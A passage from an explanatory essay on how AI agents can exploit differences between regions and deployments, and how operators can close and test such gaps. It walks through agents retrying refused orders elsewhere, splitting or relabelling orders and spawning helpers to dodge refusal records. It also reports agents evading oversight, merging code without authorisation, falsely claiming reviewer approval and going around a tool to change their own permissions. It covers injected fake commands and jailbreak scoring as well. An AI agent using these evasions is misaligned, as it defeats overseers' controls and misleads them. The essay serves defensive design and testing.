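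Reitblatt and colleagues' general solution is to stamp each message with a version number as it enters the network. The operator first installs the new rules inside the network, where they apply only to messages with the new number. Once the rules are in place everywhere, the entry switches start stamping messages with that number. Each message is then handled entirely under the old rules or entirely under the new ones. Reitblatt and colleagues proved that any property of a message's path that holds under both sets of rules also holds throughout the change. For example, if neither set lets guests log in remotely, no guest can do so during the update. The switches have to temporarily store both sets of rules.

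A company could stamp its agents' tasks in the same way. In every region, a task that began under the old policy could read records but not send mail, and a task that began under the new policy could send mail but not read records. Unlike an interim policy, this would let work continue during the change.

But messages cross a network in a fraction of a second, whereas an agent's task may run for hours under the old policy. That may be acceptable for a planned reorganisation, but not when the company is withdrawing permissions because it suspects that someone has taken control of the agent. Unlike network messages, tasks can also share a memory. If a task under the old policy saves customer records there and a task under the new policy retrieves them, the records can still leave the company.

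### Limits on a total

The guarantee for network updates covers each message separately, so it does not enforce limits on several actions combined. It would not stop two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one item, from buying two for the user who wanted one. A shared record of what remains to be bought would not stop them either if both agents can read it before either has ordered.

Zhou and Zhang recommend that the software check the remaining quantity and reserve part of it in one indivisible step. The first request to arrive reduces the quantity from one to zero, leaving nothing for the other, even if it arrives only a millisecond later. A limit on total spending would also catch the agent that splits its laptop order into smaller payments, because the payments would all draw on the same amount.

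When an agent retries a purchase, every attempt should carry the same identifier, so that a supplier that supports such identifiers can recognise the repeated order and ship only once. The agent may rewrite its order after a timeout, so it is safer for the surrounding software to attach the identifier to the reservation than for the model to generate a new one for each attempt.

Reservations also have to end. If an agent crashes after reserving the only item, nobody else can buy it. An automatic expiry would release the item, but this is safe only once the supplier has confirmed that the crashed agent's order never arrived.

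When agents work in several regions, the indivisible step has to happen in one place, and orders elsewhere must wait for it. A company can avoid most of the waiting by dividing the total among the regions in advance. It might split a daily budget of 10,000 euros into 5,000 for region A, 3,000 for B and 2,000 for C. Each region makes reservations against its own share, so the total stays within 10,000 euros even if the links between regions fail. But C would refuse a 4,000-euro order even if A and B still had 8,000 euros between them. Regions can transfer unused amounts only while they are in contact. A permission to buy a single item cannot be divided this way.

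Restrictions on information can fail in a similar way when software checks pieces of information only separately. In the main experiment of *Deny Without Disabling*, several agents each contributed a fragment of a protected record, such as 12 or 34 from the access code 1234. Checking the fragments separately allowed 413 of 480 forbidden uses of the complete record, while checking them in combination allowed none. With either approach, 459 of 480 permitted uses were completed. The researchers chose fragments that would pass the separate checks, so the 413 does not measure how common the problem is.

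A company with several regions would have to bring the fragments together before running the combined check. If one fragment passed through region A and another through region C, neither region would have the whole code. The check also has to recognise that the fragments belong together. When Zhang and colleagues spread a record across as many agents as possible, the check failed to recognise the fragments as one record in 19 of 168 cases, and the software did not block them. Blocking unidentified records would have prevented forbidden uses in such cases, but it would also have blocked permitted ones.

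### A policy that waited for sign-off

People can also cause the delay that makes a copy outdated. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that verified the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product in the United States. The compliance team decided that applicants above a certain credit score no longer needed an additional check. An automatic feed delivered the new policy to the agents' document store, but a reviewer had to approve it before the agents could use it. Until then, the agents kept applying the old policy and put those applicants through the unnecessary check.

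An internal audit found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. The outdated policy was too strict, so it inconvenienced customers instead of letting through people who should have been stopped. The lender could still have faced legal trouble, because US law prohibits unfair treatment of consumers. The paper is inconsistent about whether the sign-off step was part of the cause or a remedy introduced after the failure.

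A version check would not have helped, because the software treated the newest approved policy as current, and that was still the old one. Faster copying would not have helped either, because the new text had already arrived.

Guda and colleagues propose letting the dates set by the compliance team decide which policy is in force. If a newer version has arrived but is not yet approved, the software should assume the old one will soon be replaced and send the affected cases to human reviewers. If no policy is currently valid, the software should refuse to continue and send the case to a reviewer too. This gives reviewers time to decide without agents applying an outdated rule in the meantime. The paper does not report a trial of this change.

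The staff who handle these cases would have more work. The agents resolved about four in five cases the same day, and the rest went to staff and took up to a week. Suppose the lender receives 100 applications a day, of which 20 go to staff. If the changed rule affects a quarter of the other 80, staff would receive another 20 cases a day, twice as many as before, until the sign-off was complete.

A company could limit this drawback by treating stricter and looser policies differently. If a new policy only forbids more, the agents could apply it immediately and a reviewer could examine it afterwards, since a mistake would mostly cause unnecessary refusals. A policy that allows more would wait for approval, and people would handle the affected cases. The lender's new policy allowed more, so it would still have had to wait. But if the compliance team had added a check to stop a new kind of fraud,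 the agents would have started applying it the same day.

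## Which designs remove the gain from choosing where to act?

Keeping copies of a policy up to date closes windows, but not seams. Region B would still let the purchasing agent buy spare parts for up to 5,000 euros without approval, because that is its rule. An agent gains from a seam only if the regions treat the same order differently and the agent can choose between them. Courts, bank supervisors and energy regulators have tried to remove the difference or the choice, and similar methods exist in software.

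### A random draw in Waco

US patent owners can often sue a company in several federal court districts. The Western District of Texas includes Austin, where many technology companies have offices, and it has seven divisions. From September 2018, Alan Albright was the only district judge in its Waco division, so anyone who filed a patent case there knew who would hear it.

Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2024) explain in *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* why patent owners wanted Judge Albright to hear their cases. His standard schedule led to a trial within about 18 months, and the US patent office often declines to re-examine a patent if a trial will come first. Lawyers also considered him reluctant to declare patents invalid or transfer cases to other courts. In 2021, patent owners filed a quarter of all US patent cases in his Waco court.

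On 25 July 2022, the district's chief judge began assigning patent cases filed in Waco at random among 12 judges. Ganglmair and colleagues compared filings before and after the change with those in other districts.

| | Before the draw | After the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new cases assigned to Albright | 100% | 11% |
| New cases per month | 76 | 22 |

New filings fell by 71%. Most plaintiffs who had used Waco stopped filing there, and up to October 2023 there was no clear sign that they had taken their cases to other courts. Many of these lawsuits were apparently worth filing only if Albright was the judge.

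The researchers' model shows why a draw has this effect. If *G* is the advantage of having the preferred judge, *ρ* the chance of getting that judge and *c* the cost of suing in Waco instead of elsewhere, a plaintiff files in Waco if

*ρ* × *G* > *c*.

With an advantage of 100,000 dollars and a cost of 20,000, filing in Waco pays when *ρ* is 1. When *ρ* is 11%, the expected advantage is only 11,000 dollars, which is less than the cost. This holds even if Albright remains as favourable to patent owners as before. In the cases assigned by the draw, he scheduled trials about 162 days earlier than his colleagues, although only 15 cases had a trial date by then.

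The draw had an exception for related cases. If a judge was already hearing a case about a patent, new lawsuits by the same owner over that patent went to that judge. The law firm Goodwin counted 403 patent filings in Waco in the first seven full months, and 199 of them (49%) still went to Albright. One company filed 18 lawsuits in October 2022, and all of them went to him.

The 71% figure therefore probably overstates the fall in total filings. Ganglmair and colleagues left related cases out of their count after the order, but appear to have included them in the earlier figure of 76 a month. Goodwin's counts, which include related cases in both periods, fell 25%, from about 77 a month to 58. The exception mattered less as old cases ended, and in March 2023 Albright received only 5 of 37 filings.

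The district court's *Order Assigning the Business of the Court* (2024) continued the draw and required anyone who wanted to combine related cases to file a motion explaining why. By early 2025, Judge Albright had only 2% of the country's patent cases, according to *West Texas Judge Climbs the Rankings Using Judge Albright’s Playbook* (2025), an article by RPX, a company that tracks patent lawsuits.

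But the draw applied only to Waco. One week after it began, David Counts, the only district judge in the Midland-Odessa division of the same district, adopted patent procedures based largely on Albright's. By early 2025, he had 6% of the country's patent cases, the second-largest share of any judge. That is far below Albright's former share, so the draw still removed most of the concentration. It might have removed more if it had covered every division. An operator that distributes its agents' orders at random should include all regions, or agents may move to one it left out.

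### Trying again until the draw succeeds

A random draw works much less well if an agent can repeat it. Suppose software sends each order to one of 12 regions at random, and one of them approves everything. The chance of reaching the lenient region at least once in *n* fresh tries is

1 − (11/12)^*n*.

| Tries | Chance of reaching the lenient region |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 20 | 82% |

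An agent that sends ten orders a second can try 20 times in two seconds, and it loses almost nothing when an order is refused. Lawsuits are slower and more expensive, but some lawyers also try again. In American "Schedule A" cases, a brand owner sues dozens or hundreds of online sellers at once, which some judges allow and others do not. *Court "Sanctions" SAD Scheme Judge Shopping* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a plaintiff in Florida who sued 102 sellers and withdrew the case after an unwelcome order. Two days after the judge granted the withdrawal, the plaintiff sued the same sellers in another division and got a different judge. The new judge noticed and fined the lawyer 1,000 dollars, but kept the case.

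That penalty may be too small to discourage anyone. *Greer Burns Law Firm Sanctioned* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that a judge in Illinois went further in January 2026 and permanently dismissed a refiled case. A comparable rule for purchasing agents would permanently cancel any order that an agent resubmitted to get a different region.

Tests suggest that agents usually retry a few times rather than 20. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested software that checks agents' tool calls. One small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different forbidden actions, or about 1.9 tries per action. It made 1.4 tries per action when the refusal explained what was missing. But the software gave the same answer every time, so repeating a call gained nothing. Agents might retry more if they found that it sometimes worked.

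An operator can limit how many times an agent tries. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs agents, suggests ending the agent's turn after several refusals. This stops loops, but it can prevent the agent from finding a permitted alternative. The guide does not specify how many refusals to allow.

Drawing once per order and keeping the result is safer. Software can calculate the region from the order's number, so resubmitting the order always gives the same region. The rule for related cases similarly sends a new lawsuit over the same patent back to the first judge. In Waco, that rule undermined the draw because it sent new lawsuits back to Albright, whom plaintiffs had chosen before the draw began. A company that introduces a draw should therefore also randomly reassign existing work.

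Keeping the result of the draw fails if the agent can give its order a new number or split it into several. Even a perfect draw lets one order in 12 through the lenient region, so if the leniency is a mistake, the company should correct the region's rule instead. A draw is more useful for differences that are hard to remove. For example, some managers who approve orders will always be stricter than others, but a draw can keep the agent from choosing among them.

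### Refusals that follow the bank or the agent

US banks can change supervisors by switching between state and national charters. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) found that banks received better ratings after they switched, yet failed more often than other banks with the same ratings. Supervisors may have rated incoming banks generously to attract them.

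Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, limits such moves. A bank generally cannot convert while it is under a formal enforcement order, or under a written agreement with its supervisor about a significant problem. The *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2012), by the Federal Reserve and other supervisors, explains the exception:

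1. The new federal supervisor sends the old supervisor a plan for dealing with the problem.
2. The old supervisor has 30 days to object to the plan or the conversion.
3. If it does not object, the new supervisor must carry out the plan.

The supervisors expect to use this exception rarely. When a bank converts, its old ratings and the corrections it still has to make remain in place. The old supervisor must also disclose investigations that are likely to lead to a formal order soon, so that a bank can't escape an order by converting shortly before it is issued.

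Section 612 does not cover most conversions, so a healthy bank can still switch, often for good reasons. According to the Richmond Fed, most switches after the financial crisis were by small community banks moving from national to state charters, partly because state supervisors were closer and easier to reach. But a bank that expects trouble in a few years can also switch before its supervisor has found anything. Rezende's results help justify limiting conversions, but they don't show that Section 612 works.

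A company can apply the same idea to agents by keeping a shared record of refused effects. If region A refuses the laptop order, the company might record that this agent may not buy laptops for 4,000 euros without approval. Regions B and C check the record before they approve anything. Lian and colleagues describe a program called ClawSentry that does this within one session. It records which capabilities and targets it has denied, and blocks the agent from achieving the same effect with different wording or another tool. Its designers had malicious add-ons in mind, however, and its record covers only one session, so it would not stop an agent that started a new session in region C.

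The record must therefore be tied to an identity the agent cannot change. If it lists only the agent's session number, the agent can start a helper and pass on the task. Linking the record to the purchasing department would catch the helper, but refusing one agent would then affect every other agent in the department. A link to the user's original request is narrower and would still cover both the agent and its helper. Kaptein and colleagues propose a more general version, in which all agents are subject to the same external check, based on the agent's identity, its earlier steps, the proposed action and the state of the whole organisation.

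Recognising a repeated attempt is harder. Zhou and Zhang point out that if an agent changes its order before retrying, the new attempt may no longer have the old identifier. The record should instead describe the result of the order, such as the type of goods, the delivery address and the total amount over the day. Four orders of 1,000 euros for laptops to the same office would then match the refused order for 4,000. If the description is too broad, it will also block an unrelated order for a colleague.

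The record is also copied across regions, so region C's copy can be out of date. Region A can reduce this problem by saving the refusal in every region before sending it to the agent. The agent then cannot react to the refusal until C has it on record. This does not help if the agent sends the order to all three regions at once. To handle that case, the company has to reserve each order in one place before any region can approve it.

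Finally, some second attempts are legitimate. Region A may refuse an order for medical spare parts that the company intended region B to allow. Hugging Face's defenders, for example, turned to a model on their own computers after hosted models refused to help. Under a rule like section 612, region B could accept the order if it told region A why B's exemption applied and A did not object. For urgent parts, A would have to object within minutes rather than section 612's 30 days.

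### Checks where the electricity arrives

A regulator can check the product at its destination instead of following the actor. California imports about a third of its electricity. If its emissions cap covered only power stations in the state, suppliers could easily avoid it by generating the power in Nevada and sending it over the border. California therefore also requires companies that bring electricity into the state to hold permits for the emissions from producing it.

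Nobody can tell from electricity which power station it came from. *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the electricity sector* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Hohl, 2019) explains how California assigns emissions to the electricity it imports. If the importer owns the power station or has an approved contract with it, the state uses that station's emissions. For other imports, about 40% of the total in 2016, it assumes 0.428 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, roughly the emissions of a fairly clean gas plant.

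Importers can take advantage of this in two ways:

- **Leaving out the source.** Suppose a coal plant emits one tonne per megawatt-hour. An importer that names the plant needs 1,000 permits for 1,000 megawatt-hours. If it buys the same power on the open market without a named source, it needs only 428.
- **Swapping contracts.** Suppose a Californian company buys coal power and a company in Oregon buys power from a dam. If they exchange contracts, California's imports look clean, but the coal plant and the dam run exactly as before.

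California bans such "resource shuffling" but has published a list of transactions that do not count as violations. The list is controversial because it is hard to identify every violation in advance.

Lo Prete and colleagues compared power plants before and after the cap took effect in 2013. They estimate that the cap reduced generation at efficient gas plants in California by 14% and increased coal-fired generation in the western US by about 4%. For every 10 tonnes of emissions that California avoided, about 7 tonnes appeared elsewhere, though this estimate doesn't show how much of the shift was due to relabelling. In a simulation that they cite, only 9% of the avoided emissions appear elsewhere if the cap includes imports and the state enforces its rules against swapping. The two figures come from different methods, so the gap between them is uncertain, but it suggests that a destination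 check depends heavily on reliable labels.

For the purchasing agent, the destination could be the company's bank account, since every payment leaves from there, whichever region approved the order. The bank can see the amount and the payee, but not whether the box contains laptops or spare parts. If the bank relies on the agent's description, the agent can relabel the order, just as an importer can leave out a coal plant. The company could instead require a product code from the supplier.

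The company should also choose carefully what it assumes when proof is missing. California assumed an emissions rate lower than a coal plant's real one, so owners of coal power gained by not reporting their source. If the company treats every order without proof as an order for laptops, only agents buying real spare parts have a reason to supply the proof. A few urgent parts may then be delayed because the supplier forgot the code.

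Destination checks work best if there is only one way out. A company may be able to route all payments through one account, but an agent can leak a confidential file by email, through a website or in a message to another agent.

### A tool that does not offer the choice

An operator can also leave the choice out of the agent's tools. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested this with a hotel booking system. The agent worked for a user who had access to three hotels but was currently dealing with only one. The researchers compared three versions of the system:

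- The agent named a hotel in each request, and the software checked whether the user had access to it.
- The agent could name a hotel as before, but its instructions told it never to retrieve data about another one.
- The tool had no setting for the hotel. The software took it from the user's session.

In some trials, the user asked for another hotel's figures for a comparison, which sounds like a normal business request. In others, the agent received a message disguised as an official command to fetch them. The table shows how often agents obtained the other hotel's data in the first kind of trial.

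| Model | Ordinary request | Fake official command |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 |
| Three versions of GPT-5.6 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Two small downloadable models | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The models differed by vendor and by generation, and Claude's response depended on how the request reached it. A company that tested only Claude with fake commands might have concluded that its agents never fetched the wrong data. If it tested GPT-5.4-mini and then upgraded to GPT-5.6, its results would be out of date. The software's access check made no difference because the user was entitled to see all three hotels. The tool supplied another hotel's data all 26 times an agent asked for it in response to the ordinary request.

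The added instruction prevented every disclosure in 33 trials with the ordinary request, but Baig and colleagues calculate that the true failure rate could be as high as 10%. They also tested it only with Claude and GPT-5.6. Without the hotel setting, the tool rejected every forbidden request, including in the 24 of 56 trials in which agents visibly tried. More trials could reveal a mistake in the software, but the result does not depend on the model's judgement. Agents got the data in 12 of those trials by going around the tool, so the operator must also prevent agents from changing their own permissions.

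Whether the ordinary request should count as forbidden is debatable. The user had access to all three hotels and may have needed the comparison. The tool without a hotel setting blocks useful comparisons as well as harmful disclosures, so the user has to change hotels or ask for a different tool.

The purchasing company could remove the choice of region from its ordering tool in the same way. The agent would specify the goods, and ordinary software would choose the region from the delivery address. The agent could no longer send a refused laptop order to region C. It might still influence the choice by entering a different address, so the address should also come from the company's records. If region C goes out of service, the software has to find another region, because the agent no longer can.

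### A common minimum or the strictest rule

The agent's choice of region matters less if the regions' rules are more alike. Suppose Region D allows orders of up to 1,000 euros from any supplier without approval, while Region E allows up to 5,000 euros, but only from approved suppliers.

| Order | Region D | Region E | Strictest rule in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 euros, approved supplier | allowed | allowed | allowed |
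| 800 euros, new supplier | allowed | needs approval | needs approval |
| 4,000 euros, approved supplier | needs approval | allowed | needs approval |
| 4,000 euros, new supplier | needs approval | needs approval | needs approval |

An agent that can choose its region can place three of these orders without approval. If both regions apply the strictest rule on every point, it can place only one. The agent then gains nothing by choosing a region, but the combined policy is stricter than either region's own. As the company adds regions, the number of ordinary orders that need a manager's approval will grow.

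A common minimum is less restrictive. The company could require approval above 2,000 euros everywhere and let each region set a lower limit. An agent that moves from a region with a limit of 1,000 euros to one with a limit of 2,000 can then spend at most 1,000 euros more per order without approval, so it still has some reason to move. Bank regulation has worked similarly since 1988, when the Basel accord set minimum capital requirements for international banks. A study of bank lending between 1996 and 2007 still found that more money flowed towards countries with lighter rules.

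AI companies can set a minimum safety standard for all their models. In a coding test by Davidovich and colleagues, every Claude model they tried refused one task, so an agent could not complete it by switching among those models. Such a standard covers only the company's own products. Only Anthropic's safeguards triggered refusals on a protein-design task, so an agent with access to another vendor's models could have continued. Refusals and similar interventions rarely disrupted permitted work. They caused 18 failures in 1,335 unrestricted runs (1.3%), counting only the five combinations of model and software that they affected. They would probably disrupt tasks in biology or cybersecurity more.

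### When nobody can obey every law

An agent can obey any set of rules by doing nothing if the rules only forbid things, but not if one of them requires an action. If country Y requires a payment company to keep records of an agent's orders for five years and country Z requires it to delete them after one, there is no strictest rule to follow. The company can keep the two countries' orders in separate systems, but an order that involves both countries falls under both laws. The company has to refuse such orders in advance or ask the authorities which duty takes priority. Even refusing can break a law that requires the company to serve the customer.

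Courts in different countries can also issue conflicting orders. RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Texas judge Albright ordered the patent company Onesta to end a lawsuit against BMW in Munich. An appeals court temporarily suspended the order. Onesta could have obeyed it by withdrawing the lawsuit, but if a German court had ordered Onesta to ignore Albright's order, it could not have obeyed both. An agent should not resolve such a conflict by itself, since it might pick the order that lets it finish its task.

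Applying the strictest rule everywhere also works poorly for speech. If one country bans insults to its head of state and a chatbot applies that ban everywhere, it will refuse to write jokes that are legal in the user's own country. If a hundred countries each had a different ban, users everywhere would be subject to all hundred, and the most restrictive governments would have the most control over what anyone could discuss with the chatbot.

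The provider can apply each speech law only to users in the country that has it. Some users will get around the restriction, as they could with X's geoblock on Grok, but that may do less harm than worldwide censorship. The case for applying a strict rule everywhere is stronger for undressing people in photos, because the person in the photo suffers wherever the user lives. It is also stronger for payments, break-ins and deleting files than for political opinions. For such actions, the strictest *applicable* rule is a reasonable compromise. The applicable rules are those of the countries where the user, the provider and the people affected are, but not those of every country where the provider does business.

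### One lead supervisor

Regions can apply identical rules differently, as state and federal bank examiners did. A company can avoid this by giving one office the final say over an agent's orders in every region. This makes decisions more uniform and makes it clear who has to act when something goes wrong.

Unclear responsibility has weakened bank supervision. According to *Fixing the Fracture*, a 2025 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, poor coordination between two federal agencies let problems grow at Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. Congress later abolished one of the agencies, the Office of Thrift Supervision, but attempts to merge more of them met strong political resistance. According to the brief, overlapping supervision also slowed the response to the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and First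 Republic Bank in 2023.

Supporters of multiple supervisors argue that they offer several perspectives and that letting banks choose between them protects banks from political interference. A lenient lead supervisor also does more damage than one lenient supervisor among many. For example, 12 reviewers might face 1,200 forbidden orders, with one reviewer who approves everything.

| Arrangement | Forbidden orders approved |
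|---|---|
| Agents choose their reviewer | up to 1,200 |
| One random draw per order, no second tries | about 100 |
| One reviewer, chosen at random, decides everything | 0 or 1,200 |

The single reviewer has a one in 12 chance of being lenient, so an average of 100 forbidden orders again go through. But if the reviewer is lenient, all 1,200 go through. If each one is a payment of 4,000 euros, the company loses 4.8 million euros. A company may prefer the draw, or require two reviewers to agree, for harms it could not survive.

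It also matters who chooses the lead office. Before 2022, patent owners could choose to file in Waco, and they valued it because every case there went to a single judge, Albright. If each department can choose which office supervises its agents, the most lenient office may end up with most of them. The company should make that choice and keep the same office in charge when an agent changes region.

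A lead supervisor can become lenient without anyone noticing. Agarwal and colleagues could measure the leniency of state examiners only because federal examiners inspected the same banks. A company with a single reviewing office has no such comparison unless a second reviewer checks a sample of the same orders. In a 5% sample, the second reviewer would see about 60 of the 1,200 forbidden orders, enough to notice that the lead office approves everything. The second reviewer should decide without seeing the lead office's answer, and the agent should not know which orders are in the sample.

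## How can an operator test for gaps between regions and deployments?

An operator can find many gaps by sending the same requests to every place that checks them and comparing the decisions. Lee and colleagues did this on a small scale, sending one distressed message to four models through three interfaces. The company with the purchasing agent can do more than outside researchers because it can also withdraw permissions, read its own logs and check whether a payment went through.

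### Sending the same requests everywhere

The company first lists its enforcement points by region and product surface. For example, if its agents can order through an app, a programming interface, a chat assistant and a partner's website in each of regions A, B and C, it has 12 combinations, or cells, to test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) warns that testing a model only through its direct programming interface mischaracterises its safety as an agent. The company should therefore test each cell with the software around the model included.

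The tester also has to know which region processes each request. According to *HACO* (2026), Azure's "Global" deployment may process a request in any region that offers the model, and developers cannot see which one. A test meant to compare A with C might send both requests to A, so when possible the company should use deployments tied to a single region.

Before the test, the company writes down the answer it expects to each request.

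| Request | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops, 800 euros | allow | allow | allow |
| Laptops, 4,000 euros | needs approval | needs approval | needs approval |
| Spare parts, 4,000 euros | needs approval | allow | needs approval |
| Laptops labelled as spare parts, 4,000 euros | needs approval | needs approval | needs approval |

The list keeps testers from mistaking B's exemption for a fault. It also catches mistakes that every region shares, which a comparison between regions would miss. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) describes software that, because a component was missing, did not restrict requests to one client's data but still returned the usual success code. After fixing this, the developers ran eleven targeted cases on both editions of the platform and checked both the replies and what the database had stored.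 In one case, a user without the separate role needed to authorise a transaction tried to do so. The system refused, and the transaction stayed unauthorised. A user with the right role could then authorise the same transaction, so a general fault had not caused the refusal.

The company can run similar checks with a test supplier that records orders but ships nothing. The company should send the requests to all 12 cells in random order within a few minutes, since a policy change during the test could look like a difference between regions. The requests should also come from several countries, or the test will miss filters that depend on the user's location.

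One round of testing is not enough, because results can change within weeks. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 resellers of AI models with the official services. A retest of 35 reseller-model pairs 11 to 18 days later found that seven verdicts had changed. Each round included fresh requests to the official services, which helped to distinguish changes at the reseller from changes at the original provider. *AuthProbe* (2026), a tool that checks whether one user can read another's data, can run the same tests on every new build and on a schedule before release. The purchasing company could add a run after each policy change.

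### Timing withdrawals and following refused work

To measure a window, the company gives a test agent permission to order from the test supplier, then withdraws the permission and has the agent try an order in every cell once a second. For each cell, it records the time of the last accepted order rather than the first refusal, because after one replica refuses an order, another in the same region may accept the next.

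The result also depends on when the company withdraws permission. If it does so at a random time, a cell that relies on a five-minute lease will have two and a half minutes left on average. To measure the full window, the test agent has to renew its lease just before the withdrawal. The company should also repeat the test with one link blocked, and check the supplier's records for orders that took effect. Taking effect is the last of the stages (C0 to C5) that Liu and colleagues distinguish.

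The company can use its logs to check what real agents do after a refusal. It can search for refused orders whose result was later achieved another way, including cases where the agent changed the wording. Some matches will be legitimate, such as orders that a manager approved in the meantime. OpenAI adopted a similar approach after incidents led it to pause internal use of a new model. It now monitors whole sequences of actions, using the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

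Log reviews can find behaviour that individual checks miss. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading oversight and of overstating success each appeared in about 2% of sessions. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

A search for refusals will miss an agent that tries region C first, because it leaves none. The company should therefore also compare how orders of different values are distributed across regions. If region C usually handles a tenth of all orders but half of those between 1,000 and 5,000 euros, the company's agents may have learned to prefer it.

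### Why the average hides the gap

Suppose 11 of the 12 cells block 99% of forbidden requests and the last one blocks 60%. The average is

(11 × 99% + 60%) / 12 = 95.75%.

An agent that picks a cell at random gets 4.25% of its forbidden requests through, which matches the average, but one that can choose sends them all to the weak cell and gets 40% through. If it can try each request five times there and the attempts are independent, 92% of requests get through at least once.

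Weighting the average by traffic can hide the problem further. If the weak cell handles only 1% of requests, the weighted average is 98.6%, but the agent's chance of success there is still 40%. The company should therefore report the block rate of the worst cell an agent can reach and, for windows, the longest delay.

The worst cell in a test can look worse than it is. If all 12 cells truly block 99% of forbidden requests and each receives 100 of them, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will appear to block 97% or fewer. The company can retest the worst cell with new requests before looking for a cause, but should close it to large payments in the meantime.

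Averaging over kinds of request causes the same problem within a cell. A check might block 99% of forbidden orders and still allow every order for laptops labelled as spare parts, if these make up only 1% of the test. An agent that discovers the label will succeed every time, so the company should report results separately for each kind of request.

### What a test without failures shows

A cell that blocks every forbidden request in a test may still let some through later. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

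*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Expected passes in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

An agent that places ten orders a second makes 10,000 attempts in under 17 minutes, so a test of 300 requests is weak evidence that a check on large payments works.

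Each cell also needs enough tests of its own, because an agent that can choose between cells needs only one weak one. If the company sends 300 forbidden requests to each of the 12 cells and sees no failures, the 3,600 tests together put an upper limit of about 0.08% on the average failure rate, but the limit for any one cell is still 1%.

The formula also requires independent tests. Suppose the 300 requests consist of ten different orders, each sent 30 times. If the check is software that always treats the same order alike, the repetitions add almost no information. The company has effectively tested only ten orders, so up to 26% of similar orders might still get through. Even 300 different orders cover only the kinds the tester thought of, and an agent may try others.

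### Why outsiders can seldom run these tests

Regulators and outside researchers usually have no list of a provider's enforcement points and cannot withdraw permissions inside its systems or see its logs. OpenAI acknowledges that evidence from real use is often available only to the company that built the model, because user conversations are private.

Outsiders may not know which version they are testing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and programming interfaces of nine AI providers and found no complete link at any of them between a published safety evaluation and the version that users receive. Seven providers published safety measurements, but only Anthropic named a fixed version that users could call, and even there outsiders could not verify that the version answering a request was the one evaluated. None of the seven providers that also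 ran a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot used.

The same model name can also refer to different services. Abraham and Bucknall found that Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own interface does not have. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku directly in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud listed it for another 143 days. An outsider who tests only the original provider's service could miss both differences.

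Contracts can also discourage testing. Six of the nine providers restricted benchmarking, though most used broad clauses about competing products that might not apply to a safety researcher. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest.

One person scored the providers, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The scores measure only what providers disclose, so a provider without a public link may still keep careful internal records. Better disclosure seems feasible because the hosting service Replicate already identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents. But a code calculated from the model alone would not reveal a change to a separate safety filter.

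### Checking resold models by their answers

Outsiders have made more progress with a narrower question, which is whether a reseller delivers the model it names. If it sends requests to a cheaper model instead, the safety tests of the named model may say little about the one that answers. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, check this with obscure facts, in a process called fingerprinting:

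1. They ask the official model many obscure questions, such as the boiling point of a rare chemical, and keep those that it answers consistently. Consistent wrong answers are useful too, because other models are unlikely to make the same mistake.
2. They ask the official model again to measure how often it disagrees with its earlier answers.
3. They put the same questions to the reseller. If its answers differ from the stored ones more often than the official model's own variation can explain, they flag it.

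When researchers repeated a question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer 1.3% of the time. On one reseller's platform, 43.8% of the answers differed.

Fang and colleagues flagged 12 of 42 resold models across eleven platforms, and ten of the 12 were versions of Claude. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper offer failed on five of those platforms, and the more expensive offer failed on one.

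In controlled tests, the method flagged none of 44 genuine models under normal conditions, and two of 80 when the researchers changed the models' instructions. By the earlier formula, no false alarms in 44 tests still allows a false alarm rate as high as about 6.6%. That rate would produce about three false flags among 42 resold models, so it cannot explain the 12 that the method flagged. But a flag shows only that the answers differ, and the cause could be a hidden instruction or an update instead of another model.

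Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, reached a higher figure with an older fingerprinting method, LLMmap. Eleven of the 24 resold models they tested (45.83%) failed. In their own controlled test, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of genuine models and missed 5% of substitutes, but Fang and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged five of 16 genuine models. At that rate, seven or eight of the 24 would fail even if every reseller were honest. However, LLMmap correctly recognised all eight official models in the audit, which would be unlikely if its error rate were that high. Some substitution probably occurred, but the exact share is uncertain.

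The resold models were not consistently less safe than the official ones. Zhang and colleagues tried to get models to give harmful answers and scored each attack, with higher scores meaning more harmful answers. One attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on the official service and about 0.67 at all three resellers. A different attack on GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 on the official service and 0.04 at one reseller.

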